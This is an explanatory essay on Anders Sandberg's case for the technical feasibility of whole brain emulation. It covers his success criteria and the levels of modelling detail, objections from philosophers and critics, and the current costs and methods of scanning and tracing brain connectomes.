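# Anders Sandberg's case that whole brain emulation is technically feasible

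## What Sandberg claims and what would count as success

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run it on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has done this for any mammal. Writers have explored the idea since the 1920s, often under the name "uploading", and philosophers have used it mostly as a thought experiment about minds and identity. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*, treats it as an engineering proposal and asks what would have to be true for it to work. WBE is attractive partly because it would produce software intelligence by copying biological intelligence, perhaps without anyone understanding how that intelligence works.

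An emulation reproduces all the relevant properties of a system, including its internal causal workings, whereas a simulation reproduces only some. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical report known as the Roadmap, defines the difference formally. Suppose a system has an internal state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

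*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

### Origin and method

The argument goes back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. Specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology worked through what WBE would require, and left the philosophy of mind, personal identity and ethics for another occasion. The Roadmap grew out of a paper circulated among them. Sandberg returned to the philosophy at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Müller (2012) collected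 the conference papers in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, though the publisher dates the chapters 2013.

Technologies that exist only on paper invite hand-waving. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a remedy from the writer Nick Szabo: whoever proposes such a technology should list the assumptions that nobody has tested, and design experiments to test them. In the chapter Sandberg applies this to WBE, and refuses two shortcuts on the way. One is incredulity. People have scanned or simulated genomes, proteins and integrated circuits that looked out of reach a few years earlier, so the feeling that a brain is just too complicated is poor evidence. The other shortcut runs in the opposite direction. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, gave the name "first step fallacy" to the habit of treating an early prototype as proof of eventual success. That leaves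 the slower method of listing the preconditions and looking for one that fails:

- **Physicalism and observability:** everything that matters about a brain depends on physical properties that someone could in principle observe.
- **Functionalism and multiple realizability:** copying the functional relationships copies what matters, whatever the hardware.
- **Non-organicism:** the builders need to understand the parts and their interactions, and can do without understanding the whole.
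- **Computability:** a computer can calculate what the brain does.
- **Scale separation:** below some level of detail, finer events average out.
- **Brain-centredness:** the model needs only part of the body and its surroundings.
- **Tractability:** people can measure the components, scan a whole brain and muster the computing power.

If no precondition fails, WBE remains possible but not necessarily likely, and the list of preconditions may be incomplete. Sandberg admits that the brain may contain undiscovered kinds of interaction, and that the only way to be certain a model includes every relevant process is to succeed in emulating a brain.

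### The 6502

The chapter's model case is a computer chip. The MOS 6502 and its near-twin, the 6507, powered the Apple I and the Atari games console. The 6502's designers laid it out by hand, and no digital plan was available. In *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) describe how they recovered the design from a physical chip. They photographed its surface at high resolution, stripped it down to the silicon substrate, photographed that, and aligned the two images. From these images they drew polygons for each physical layer. Simple rules govern how overlapping layers form transistors and connections, so the team could use software to work out the circuit from the polygons. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and caught all of them during the work.

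Sandberg notes that the resulting simulation of 3,510 transistors ignores resistance, capacitance and signal delays, and uses simple heuristics where a transistor behaves in an analogue way. The old programs still run because a digital circuit treats a slightly wrong voltage as the same one or zero. The question of scale separation is whether brains also have a level below which such details can be ignored.

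Sandberg writes that the simulation can run any program the original could, which is almost right. According to the project's wiki page *6502 Unsupported Opcodes*, a few undocumented instructions leave parts of the chip at marginal voltages, and the simulator may not match the chip when running them. Some of these instructions give different results on different chips, so no deterministic model could match every chip. Even for a chip, then, whether a copy is "faithful" depends on which behaviour somebody cares about.

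A chip is also a much easier case than a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, point out that the chip has one type of transistor, with three terminals and a known, deterministic response. The human brain has hundreds of types of neurons, a similar diversity of proteins at each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), and several sources of randomness. Jonas and Kording used the same reconstruction to test neuroscience methods, disabling transistors one at a time while the chip loaded Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They found transistors that only one game needed, but this brought them no closer to knowing how the processor works, even though their copy ran perfectly. This fits Sandberg's view that one can copy a system without explaining it.

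Another difference, however, makes a brain harder to emulate than a 6502 processor. Any 6502 will do for an Atari, because the game is stored in a cartridge outside the processor. A person's memories and habits are in the brain tissue, so a scan would have to capture them as well as the brain's basic workings.

### Six criteria and three kinds of validity

"Success" could mean several things here, and Sandberg separates six of them:

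1. **Functional brain emulation.** The model shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Its small-scale dynamics are of the right general kind but do not add up to meaningful behaviour.
2. **Species generic brain emulation.** It produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, with nothing that belongs to the individual whose brain went into the scanner.
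3. **Individual brain emulation.** Its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other brain.
4. **Social role-fit emulation**, or person emulation. It can fill a particular social role, for example by performing all the tasks of a normal human job.
5. **Mind emulation.** It has subjective experiences of the same kind that the original brain would have had.
6. **Personal identity emulation.** It is a continuation of the original person, who would be rational to care about its future as their own.

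The Roadmap lists the same six criteria under different numbers, after preliminary stages such as a complete scan, and declines to examine the last three. It also notes that the relations between the criteria are not obvious. They form a less strict sequence than their numbering suggests, since an emulation that met criterion 2 could presumably learn a trade and then do a human job without resembling anyone in particular. The 6502 team reached something like criterion 2 for chips.

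Outsiders can observe success on criteria 1 to 4, though the fourth is borderline because it depends on how other people respond. Sandberg suggests a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell from the responses whether they are dealing with the person or the copy. Criteria 5 and 6 have no such test. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, one respondent explained that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by the definition of "faithful", go on expressing enthusiasm. Its enthusiasm would therefore not be evidence that anyone had survived.

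Even the observable criteria raise the question of how to show that a model matches its original. Sandberg takes three kinds of validity from the simulation theorist Bernard Zeigler. A model has replicative validity when it matches data already observed from the real system, and predictive validity when it matches data before anyone collects them. It has structural validity when it produces the right behaviour in the same way as the real system, so that every relationship between the real parts has a counterpart in the model. WBE requires structural validity by definition, but nobody can observe it directly. Scanning will probably destroy the brain, which may also rule out prediction in the simple sense. That would leave only a good match with old data, which is weaker evidence that the emulation matches the brain.

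Zanichelli and colleagues have since defined a "minimal brain emulation" by the model's internal properties, including the accuracy of its connections, its range of cell types and its capacity to rewire itself. A model that meets this definition counts as an emulation but may be a bad one, and they report that the field still lacks standard criteria for telling good emulations from bad ones. They exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey.

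### What the copy must preserve

Sandberg starts from a form of physicalism in which everything that matters in brains supervenes on the physical, meaning that two brains could not differ in any way that matters without some physical difference. Whole brain emulation also requires that all the relevant properties be observable in principle. AI in general does not require this, because an engineer can design an intelligent machine from scratch without observing a brain. If nobody can observe how the brain's properties work together, nobody can build a brain emulation at all. If people can observe the general workings but not some individual details, they might build emulations and still be unable to copy any particular person.

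The other commitments are functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the role they play, and multiple realizability, the view that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Sandberg says that WBE is committed to functionalism, but a page later he says that emulation up to criterion 4 does not seem to depend on strong metaphysical assumptions. These statements are consistent if functionalism has a weaker and a stronger form. Criteria 1 to 4 require only that the copied functional relationships produce the right activity and behaviour. For criterion 5 they must also produce experience, and philosophers disagree about whether they would.

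No one thinks copying the brain alone would be enough. The brain exchanges signals with the world through the body, which also acts on the brain directly, as when hormones and stomach contractions produce hunger. Sandberg therefore includes some body and some environment in the emulation, but is unsure how much. Extreme versions of the extended mind hypothesis, which counts tools and surroundings as parts of the mind, would require a whole simulated social and physical world, or a robot body in the real one. Sandberg replies that people with severe disabilities plainly have minds and selves. This is good evidence that a mind can manage with few movements or senses, but weaker evidence that it can manage without body chemistry, since a paralysed person still has hormones. He expects medicine and video games to produce adequate body models well before WBE needs them.

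### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, agrees that embodiment is not a deep obstacle, because anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely give it inputs, outputs and a few objects to handle. He worries instead about whether copying a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them, would be enough to produce a mind.

His answer depends on the theory of consciousness. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when another thought is about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when many other processes, such as reasoning and speech, can use it. Both theories describe functional relations, so they allow for a conscious emulation. The biological theory, which Mandelbaum takes from the philosopher Ned Block, does not, because it ties experience to the brain's own machinery, in particular to the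 way signals pass between electrical and chemical form.

One argument for the biological theory comes from an old experiment in which subjects briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. When asked to report all the letters, they can report only three or four. But when cued afterwards to any one row, they can report three or four letters from that row. Block infers that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could access only a few. If he is right, people experience more than they can access, which conflicts with the workspace theory's identification of experience with access. The inference is open to dispute, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is one of the few live options, not that it is true.

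Mandelbaum's second argument needs no theory of consciousness. Connectomes leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse, and in people a drug can bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring. So Mandelbaum argues that either the biological theory is right, or the functions that make up a mind lie below the level of the neuron, in which case copying becomes far harder than enthusiasts suppose.

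This criticism does not apply to Sandberg, because he and Bostrom never proposed to copy wiring alone. Their scale of modelling detail includes ion channels and "modulation states" at level 5 and neurotransmitter concentrations at level 6, and the consensus at the 2007 workshop was that WBE would need something between levels 4 and 6. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, raises the same objection in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, writing that nearly everyone in the debate had expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient. The second horn still raises a point about the resources required, which grow with every extra level of detail.

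Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation without experience would be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and a system without wants may not have beliefs either. Without wants or beliefs, it would be a "giant calculator" that nobody knew how to use. Hanson replies that an emulation by definition behaves as its original would, and that employers have never needed to know whether their staff have real motives or only act as if they do. One commenter on the post fairly objected that Mandelbaum was describing a copy of the wiring alone, which might well behave differently from the original.

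But this helps Sandberg more than it hurts him. If leaving out the chemistry makes the copy listless, it visibly fails criteria 2 to 4, and the builders know they need a finer model. If leaving something out doesn't affect behaviour, it doesn't prevent the copy from meeting criteria 1 to 4, because none of them requires consciousness.

The objection stands for criteria 5 and 6, and other theorists have pressed it harder. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch hold that a computer simulating the brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would still not be conscious, just as a simulated star does not bend space around the machine that runs it. On their integrated information theory, experience depends on a system's physical causal structure, and a digital computer has the wrong kind whatever software it runs. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) extends the point to any human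 function that a computer might emulate. If the theory is right, a more detailed scan would not help, though hardware built more like a brain might.

Block has not given up, and in a 2025 paper he argued that theorists neglect a compelling alternative to computational views. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blogger's summary of the paper, describes this alternative as the view that consciousness needs the biological processes underneath the brain's computations. Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block on the Mindscape podcast in January 2026, thought he was fairly open-minded about which materials might support consciousness.

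The doubt about criterion 5 also applies to criterion 6. Mandelbaum argues that what it is like to be you has some bearing on who you are, so a copy that felt nothing, or felt quite different, would be a poor candidate for your survival. Settling criterion 5 would still leave criterion 6 open, because some supporters of WBE regard every copy as a new person from the moment it branches off. These questions are central for someone who hopes to live on as an emulation, but matter little to someone who wants emulations for the work they could do.

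Sandberg sees no fundamental obstacle to WBE, "merely a large amount of engineering and research", but warns that extrapolations of technology and neuroscience are untrustworthy, especially when a foundational objection may still emerge. He finds no decisive argument against WBE in the philosophy of mind, and suggests that this may be partly because the criteria for success are still "relatively floating".

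## How fine a level of detail must be copied

Anyone building a brain emulation has to decide how much detail to include. Copying every atom would presumably be enough, but no computer could run the model. A model of only the main brain regions would run easily without reproducing any particular person. John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop, proposed a scale for the options in between, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels. From level 4 to level 10, each model keeps what the previous level contains and adds finer detail.

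| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, linked in the pattern common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
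| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages, modulation states |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
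| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 1 model needs little data but requires a full theory of how the mind processes information, which nobody has. The theory behind a level 10 model is mostly basic mechanics, but the model needs the position of every molecule. Whole brain emulation uses more data and computing so that it can rely on less theory.

The workshop's consensus on levels 4 to 6 came from an informal poll. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, though later ones could run mostly at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, but that a full account of what neurons compute would probably need level 6 or finer.

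The poll proves very little. Sandberg and Bostrom thank only thirteen participants by name, and people who attend a workshop on how to build a WBE are unlikely to think it hopeless. Sandberg himself writes that the result "merely represents an opinion".

*What are memories made of?*, a more formal survey of neuroscientists in 2025, found that most respondents thought long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details. But they did not agree on which scale is critical, and a majority would rule out only the atomic details of biological molecules and anything finer. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that memories could be extracted from a preserved brain. Respondents were similarly divided on whether a whole brain emulation could, in theory, be created from one.

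### Scale separation

Sandberg hopes to settle the question with a general principle instead. A system has scale separation when events below some level of detail average out, so a model can omit them and still get the larger behaviour right. Gases have it because their pressure and temperature obey simple equations however the individual molecules collide. Digital chips have it too, which is why the copy of the 6502 could omit small errors in voltage. Turbulent flow lacks it because large and small eddies affect each other, so a simulation that omits the fine motion produces flows that no real fluid would show.

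If brains were like this at every scale, WBE would fail, because every scan and model has a finite resolution and events below that resolution would keep changing what happens above it. The model might still usefully simulate one phenomenon, but it would not reproduce the brain's internal causes.

That is the extreme case, however. Even turbulence follows equations that treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. Similarly, a brain with no cut-off at the synapse might still have one at a finer level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation might use a simplified model of each synapse instead of its detailed chemistry, or track concentrations instead of individual molecules. They also consider a cut-off at the level of atoms, which would require an enormous amount of computation. Whether emulation is practical therefore depends on whether there is a cut-off at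 a level that people can feasibly scan and compute.

Sandberg does not claim that scales separate as cleanly in brains as in gases. Populations of neurons, single neurons and ion channels often differ in scale by only one or two orders of magnitude, and averaging over the smaller ones may add noise to the model. Modellers also like to separate fast processes from slow ones, using one set of equations for firing and another for learning. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that this separation is hard to maintain in realistic models, because voltage, calcium and conductance interact at the synapse.

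### The argument from noise

Sandberg bases his case for a usable cut-off on the conditions in which brains have to work. Nutrients vary, parasites and small injuries do damage, development is imprecise, and molecules jostle at random. An animal whose behaviour depended on exact microscopic details would act erratically in these conditions, so evolution should have favoured brains that correct small disturbances or are unaffected by them. If that is right, a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's normal noise should behave much as the brain does, as long as the errors are the kind the brain can correct. Thermal and chemical noise is significant at scales finer than the synapse, so Sandberg expects error correction, and with it scale separation, at about the level of synapses and neurons.

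The clearest evidence that an emulation need not copy every detail is that neurons fire in an all-or-nothing way. A slightly different voltage produces the same spike, at most a little earlier or later. Spike timing is already imprecise, because randomness in the ion channels can shift a spike by milliseconds.

Synapses are noisy too. When a spike arrives, about 13,000 calcium ions enter the sending side of the synapse, but only about 250 enter the receiving side. If the ions arrive independently, each count will vary by roughly its square root, which is about 1% of 13,000 but 6% of 250. With numbers this small, a smooth average concentration no longer describes the chemistry well. But there is evidence that synapses change strength in discrete steps, which would let them keep the same strength despite small fluctuations.

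These small numbers also create a difficulty for Sandberg. The Roadmap cites modelling work in which chemical switches that are stable in larger volumes become unstable in a space the size of a synaptic spine, the tiny bump on the receiving neuron. Real synapses are more reliable than that, probably because proteins bind together into complexes or because membranes confine the reactions. Those details belong to levels 8 and 9. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model may need only the statistics of the complexes, which would keep the cut-off at a coarser level, but they have not shown this.

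Houweling and Brecht (2008) trained rats to respond when an electrode stimulated a single neuron in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Because one neuron could sway the animal's behaviour, there is no scale separation between the firing of single neurons and behaviour. The effect was small, as stimulation worked in only about 5% of trials and often produced just a weak, slow bias, but it is still a good reason not to average over whole groups of neurons. It is a weaker argument against a cut-off at the synapse, since it is unclear whether stimulating a single synapse could have the same effect.

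### Random noise and systematic error

The noise argument is weaker than it seems, because modelling errors are often not random. If a model gets each of a neuron's 10,000 equally strong synapses wrong by 1%, and the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input is off by about 0.01%. But if the model makes every synapse 1% too strong, the total is always 1% too high. Learning could then make the error larger.

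Sandberg's condition that the errors be of a correctable type allows for this, but it leaves open which errors qualify. Brains do correct some systematic errors, for instance by making neurons less excitable when activity stays too high. An emulation will do the same only if it includes the mechanisms that make these corrections. Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression helps regulate how readily synapses change, and gene expression first appears at level 7. A level 5 model might therefore leave out the process that would have corrected its errors.

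The argument also doesn't establish which variables an emulation can omit. A brain may tolerate fluctuations in a chemical and still need the chemical. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain. A common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory. They also cite genetic studies of more than 200,000 people, which found hundreds of sites linked to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect.

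All of these people have working brains, so these differences are no obstacle to criterion 2, a generic human brain. They matter more for criterion 3, which requires the emulation to resemble one particular brain. Evolution favours brains that work, but a disturbance that changed someone's temperament might leave them just as likely to have children. The noise argument is therefore stronger support for copying a generic human brain than for copying a particular person's. In Sandberg's favour, people stay recognisably themselves through fevers and general anaesthetics, which disturb the brain far more than everyday noise does.

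### Neuromodulators, glia and dendrites

Recent work has not settled which of the finer details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. They list neuromodulators, particular proteins, direct electrical links between neurons, and glia (brain cells that are not neurons) among the poorly understood candidates.

Neuromodulators are the strongest candidates for inclusion in the model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that including all of their interactions was "probably crucial", because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit them, and that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators. Reproducing a few behaviours of a fly or a worm without neuromodulators does not show that a whole brain emulation could leave them out.

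Some neuromodulators are probably still undiscovered. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that about 50 more transmitters awaited discovery, based on the number of receptors in the human genome with no known partner. Sandberg argues that such discoveries add to the list of things to model but don't require the whole model to be more detailed. An entirely new form of interaction would be a bigger problem, and nobody can put an upper limit on how many of those remain to be found.

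Sandberg and Bostrom rate the need to model glia as only "possible", although glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons and waves of calcium spread through networks of them. Glial signals change over seconds rather than milliseconds, so a model could update them less often.

It is unclear how finely an emulation must model dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Modellers divide a neuron into as many as thousands of compartments and calculate the voltage in each. Merging compartments saves computing, but Linssen and Koene point out that the error grows gradually as the number falls, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. This looks more like a trade-off between accuracy and computing than like the sharp boundary in a digital chip.

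Simplification seems to work better for the firing pattern. Eugene Izhikevich's 2003 model uses two variables and is designed to reproduce the pattern of spikes rather than the biophysics behind it. It reproduces 21 of the firing features on his list, compared with 19 for the standard Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the ion channels explicitly. But the comparison leaves out dendrites and synapses, which account for much of the difficulty.

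Linssen and Koene, who take the feasibility of WBE as an axiom, propose choosing the level of detail by testing how well the emulated person performs a wide range of tasks. They admit that some processes may have effects that only a specific test would reveal. Zanichelli and colleagues would rather start with small animals, collecting data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individuals to find out which details a faithful model needs. This is a better method than polling experts, though a detail that isn't needed to emulate a worm may still matter in a human.

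In the meantime, it is safer to keep too much detail than too little. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because builders will not yet know what they can remove. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports that most people who preserve brains for possible revival similarly want to keep as much molecular structure as possible, since nobody can yet say which parts will matter.

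### Computability, measurement and chaos

Even at the right level of detail, emulation works only if a computer can run the model. WBE assumes that brain activity is Turing-computable, meaning that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate it. An uncomputable process in the brain would not prevent emulation if it had no effect on behaviour. Sandberg knows of many claims that the brain does something uncomputable, but no convincing evidence for them. Such evidence would be hard to get. It could come from finding a mental ability that no computer could have, or from emulations that kept failing for no other apparent reason.

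Component tractability is the further assumption that people can understand and measure the smallest parts in the model. Sandberg tests it against the physicist Roger Penrose's 1989 proposal that quantum effects are essential to the mind. If Penrose is right, the parts to copy may be quantum states that nobody can measure even in principle. A quantum computer might then be able to run a mind, but no scanner could copy a particular person's mind into it.

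Sandberg and Bostrom think it very unlikely that WBE will need quantum computation. They cite an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that the relevant quantum states in neurons would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude too short to affect normal neural activity. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that something may protect these states for longer. That is possible, but no known function of neurons seems to require it.

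Chaos is a different problem, because tiny differences in the starting state of a chaotic system grow until two copies behave quite differently. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, so the brain almost certainly contains chaos. An emulation would therefore soon diverge from the original. The Roadmap's strict definition requires matching outputs, so the copy would not count as an emulation.

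Sandberg answers that an emulation has to follow a course the brain could have taken, not the exact one it would have taken. Slightly different noise would have put the original on a different course too, and it would still have been the same brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's noise. Some divergence is even required, because an emulation that had new experiences but did not change as a real brain would is not a successful copy.

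This is a good answer, but it makes emulations harder to test. An examiner cannot compare the two brains moment by moment, and has to judge whether the emulation is doing something the original might have done. Each brain lives only once, so nobody can observe everything it might have done.

### Shores on analog signals and wild noise

In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) accepts that minds emerge from physical machinery but doubts that digital machinery is good enough. Spikes are discrete, but the interval between two spikes and the strength of a synapse can take any value. A digital computer always has gaps between the values it can represent.

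Sandberg and Bostrom had already replied that noise makes the gaps between stored values irrelevant. A signal stored with M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit. In recordings of the brain's electrical fields, firing neurons cause fluctuations of around a millivolt, against background noise of tens of microvolts. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most about 100, or 40 decibels. Seven bits can match that, and more bits would only record noise.

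Shores turns this into an "argument for noise". He cites research in which analog noise helped artificial neural networks learn by pushing them to try new settings, and concludes that an emulation may need analog hardware. But a digital computer can also add noise. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest using pseudorandom numbers that take a very long time to repeat, or connecting the computer to a physical source of randomness.

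Shores then argues that the brain's noise may be too wild to imitate. Some research finds that neural activity contains 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called such noise "wild" because extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts and each event can affect others much later. Programs can generate noise with both properties, so wildness alone does not make the brain's noise impossible to imitate.

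The 1/f pattern is more of a challenge to scale separation. It has no typical timescale, which could mean that fast and slow processes in the brain are linked, as they are in turbulence. But many independent processes running at different speeds can add up to the same pattern, so it may not conflict with scale separation.

Shores also asks what a faithful copy of a slot machine would do. If it gave the same results as the original, people could use it to predict a machine that is supposed to be unpredictable. If it gave different results, its behaviour would drift away from the original's, and Shores suggests that an emulated person might become someone else in the same way. Sandberg's answer on chaos implies that a slot machine with the same odds is a good copy, whatever it pays out on a given day. Whether a person survives in a copy that diverges is a question about criterion 6, and making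 the model more accurate would not settle it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility claim

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make a more sweeping claim. They argue that human-level AI would require a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system", and that an emulation requires a mathematical model able to predict the system's behaviour. They hold that building such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible, and compare it to building a perpetual motion machine. If they are right, WBE fails whether or not there are other routes to AI.

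Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove their claim. It has been proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one can leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the known modelling methods, argue that each falls short, and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as doubting that better ones will come. At most this shows that nobody knows how to model such systems, not that nobody ever could.

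Rapaport adds that a model can be imperfect and still do its job. In another example of scale separation, a balloonist does not need to track every atom of gas in the balloon, and would find the extra information distracting. But Rapaport is defending AI in general, which only has to fall somewhere within the range of human intelligence, and he says that emulating the brain is not its goal. A model that meets this standard could still be too inaccurate to reproduce a particular person.

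Sandberg's answer on chaos is more useful against the demand for prediction. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximate model must fail because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality". A perfect biological duplicate of a brain would also deviate from the original if it had different noise, so deviation alone doesn't show that a copy is bad.

An emulator applies local rules to each part of the brain, and the behaviour of the whole follows from them. It does not need a single equation for the whole brain. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the working parts of an organism are also complex systems, so they would expect the local rules to fail too. Whether the rules fail depends on how closely a model can match a real neuron or synapse, and on how much error the rest of the brain can tolerate. Both are questions for experiment, and a general argument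 about complex systems cannot settle them.

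## Scanning a brain, building the model and checking it

Sandberg expected that scanning would probably destroy the brain, and so far every method of mapping a brain's wiring in full detail has required a dead brain. In the usual procedure, described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies to hold the tissue in place. They remove the brain, divide it into slabs if it is large, and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. Slabs about a millimetre thick have worked well, but they are harder to cut cleanly from bigger brains. Any lost tissue makes it harder to follow a nerve fibre from one section to the next.

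### Imaging

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that a scan would need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Researchers now usually aim for 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. A 10-nanometre voxel has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres, compared with 1,250 for theirs, so a scan at that resolution would produce about the same amount of data. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide.

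Microscopes could already resolve the finest fibres when Sandberg wrote, but only in tiny pieces of tissue. He cited arguments that the methods could be scaled up to a whole mouse brain "in the very near future", which was too optimistic. By 2025 the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone had densely reconstructed was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up about 0.2% of the brain.

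The remaining problem is mostly scale. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each scanning with 91 beams at once, would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume. Its images would fill at least two zettabytes, and all the world's digital storage holds about 16. However, one compression method makes such images 128 times smaller without compromising the later steps.

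Expansion microscopy may make electron microscopes unnecessary. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. In a 2025 demonstration, Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. That is slower than the best electron microscopes, but the equipment is far cheaper. The method can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss, and a model at level 5 or 6 needs this chemical information as well as the wiring.

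### Tracing and proofreading

Software then follows each neuron through the stack of images. It makes two kinds of mistake: it splits one neuron into several pieces, or it merges different neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even rare mistakes add up, and people have to find and correct them. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. Schons led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and the two sources give these costs:

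| Map | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | About $16,500 in today's money |
| Recent zebrafish larvae | About $100 |
| Rodents, proofreading alone | About $1,000 |
| Needed to map a mouse brain for $1 billion | $10 |
| Needed to map a human brain for $1 billion | $0.01 |

The cost-per-neuron threshold for mapping a human brain depends heavily on the budget. A summary of the project's findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), allows $100 billion, or a little over $1 per neuron.

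In 2023 the research charity Wellcome estimated that imaging a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it would cost $7–21 billion, according to Schons. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at roughly 100,000 person-years. That is only about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, so the estimate assumes that most of them are much easier than the 40-hour ones. Zanichelli and colleagues give a looser figure of "upwards of $1 billion" for the proofreading.

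Automation has since made these estimates look too high. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that proposes ways to join the fragments of a neuron and then checks whether the result is shaped like a real one. It made proofreading up to 84 times faster on high-quality images of mouse cortex. If that gain held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to about $80–250 million. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that the result still has to carry over to other datasets and kinds of microscope.

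E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which serves as a barcode. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it was with single-colour labels. But the viruses have to reach almost every neuron, and one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. They also have to do this while the animal is alive, so barcoding could not help with a brain that is already preserved.

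Proofreading was still the rate-limiting step in mapping brains at this resolution in 2026, according to Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) in *ConnectomeBench2*. They have released more than 716,000 expert corrections from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, and trained a single AI model on them. Forecasts of the cost of mapping have nevertheless fallen quickly. Schons thinks a mouse map is possible for about $100 million in five years, and Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest nearer $30 million. Both figures are hoped-for costs of methods that nobody has yet used on a whole mouse brain.

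### Copying without understanding

Even a perfect map would show only the shape of a dead brain. The builders would also need to know how each cell and synapse had behaved. Under the assumption of non-organicism, they would need to understand these parts but not the brain as a whole.

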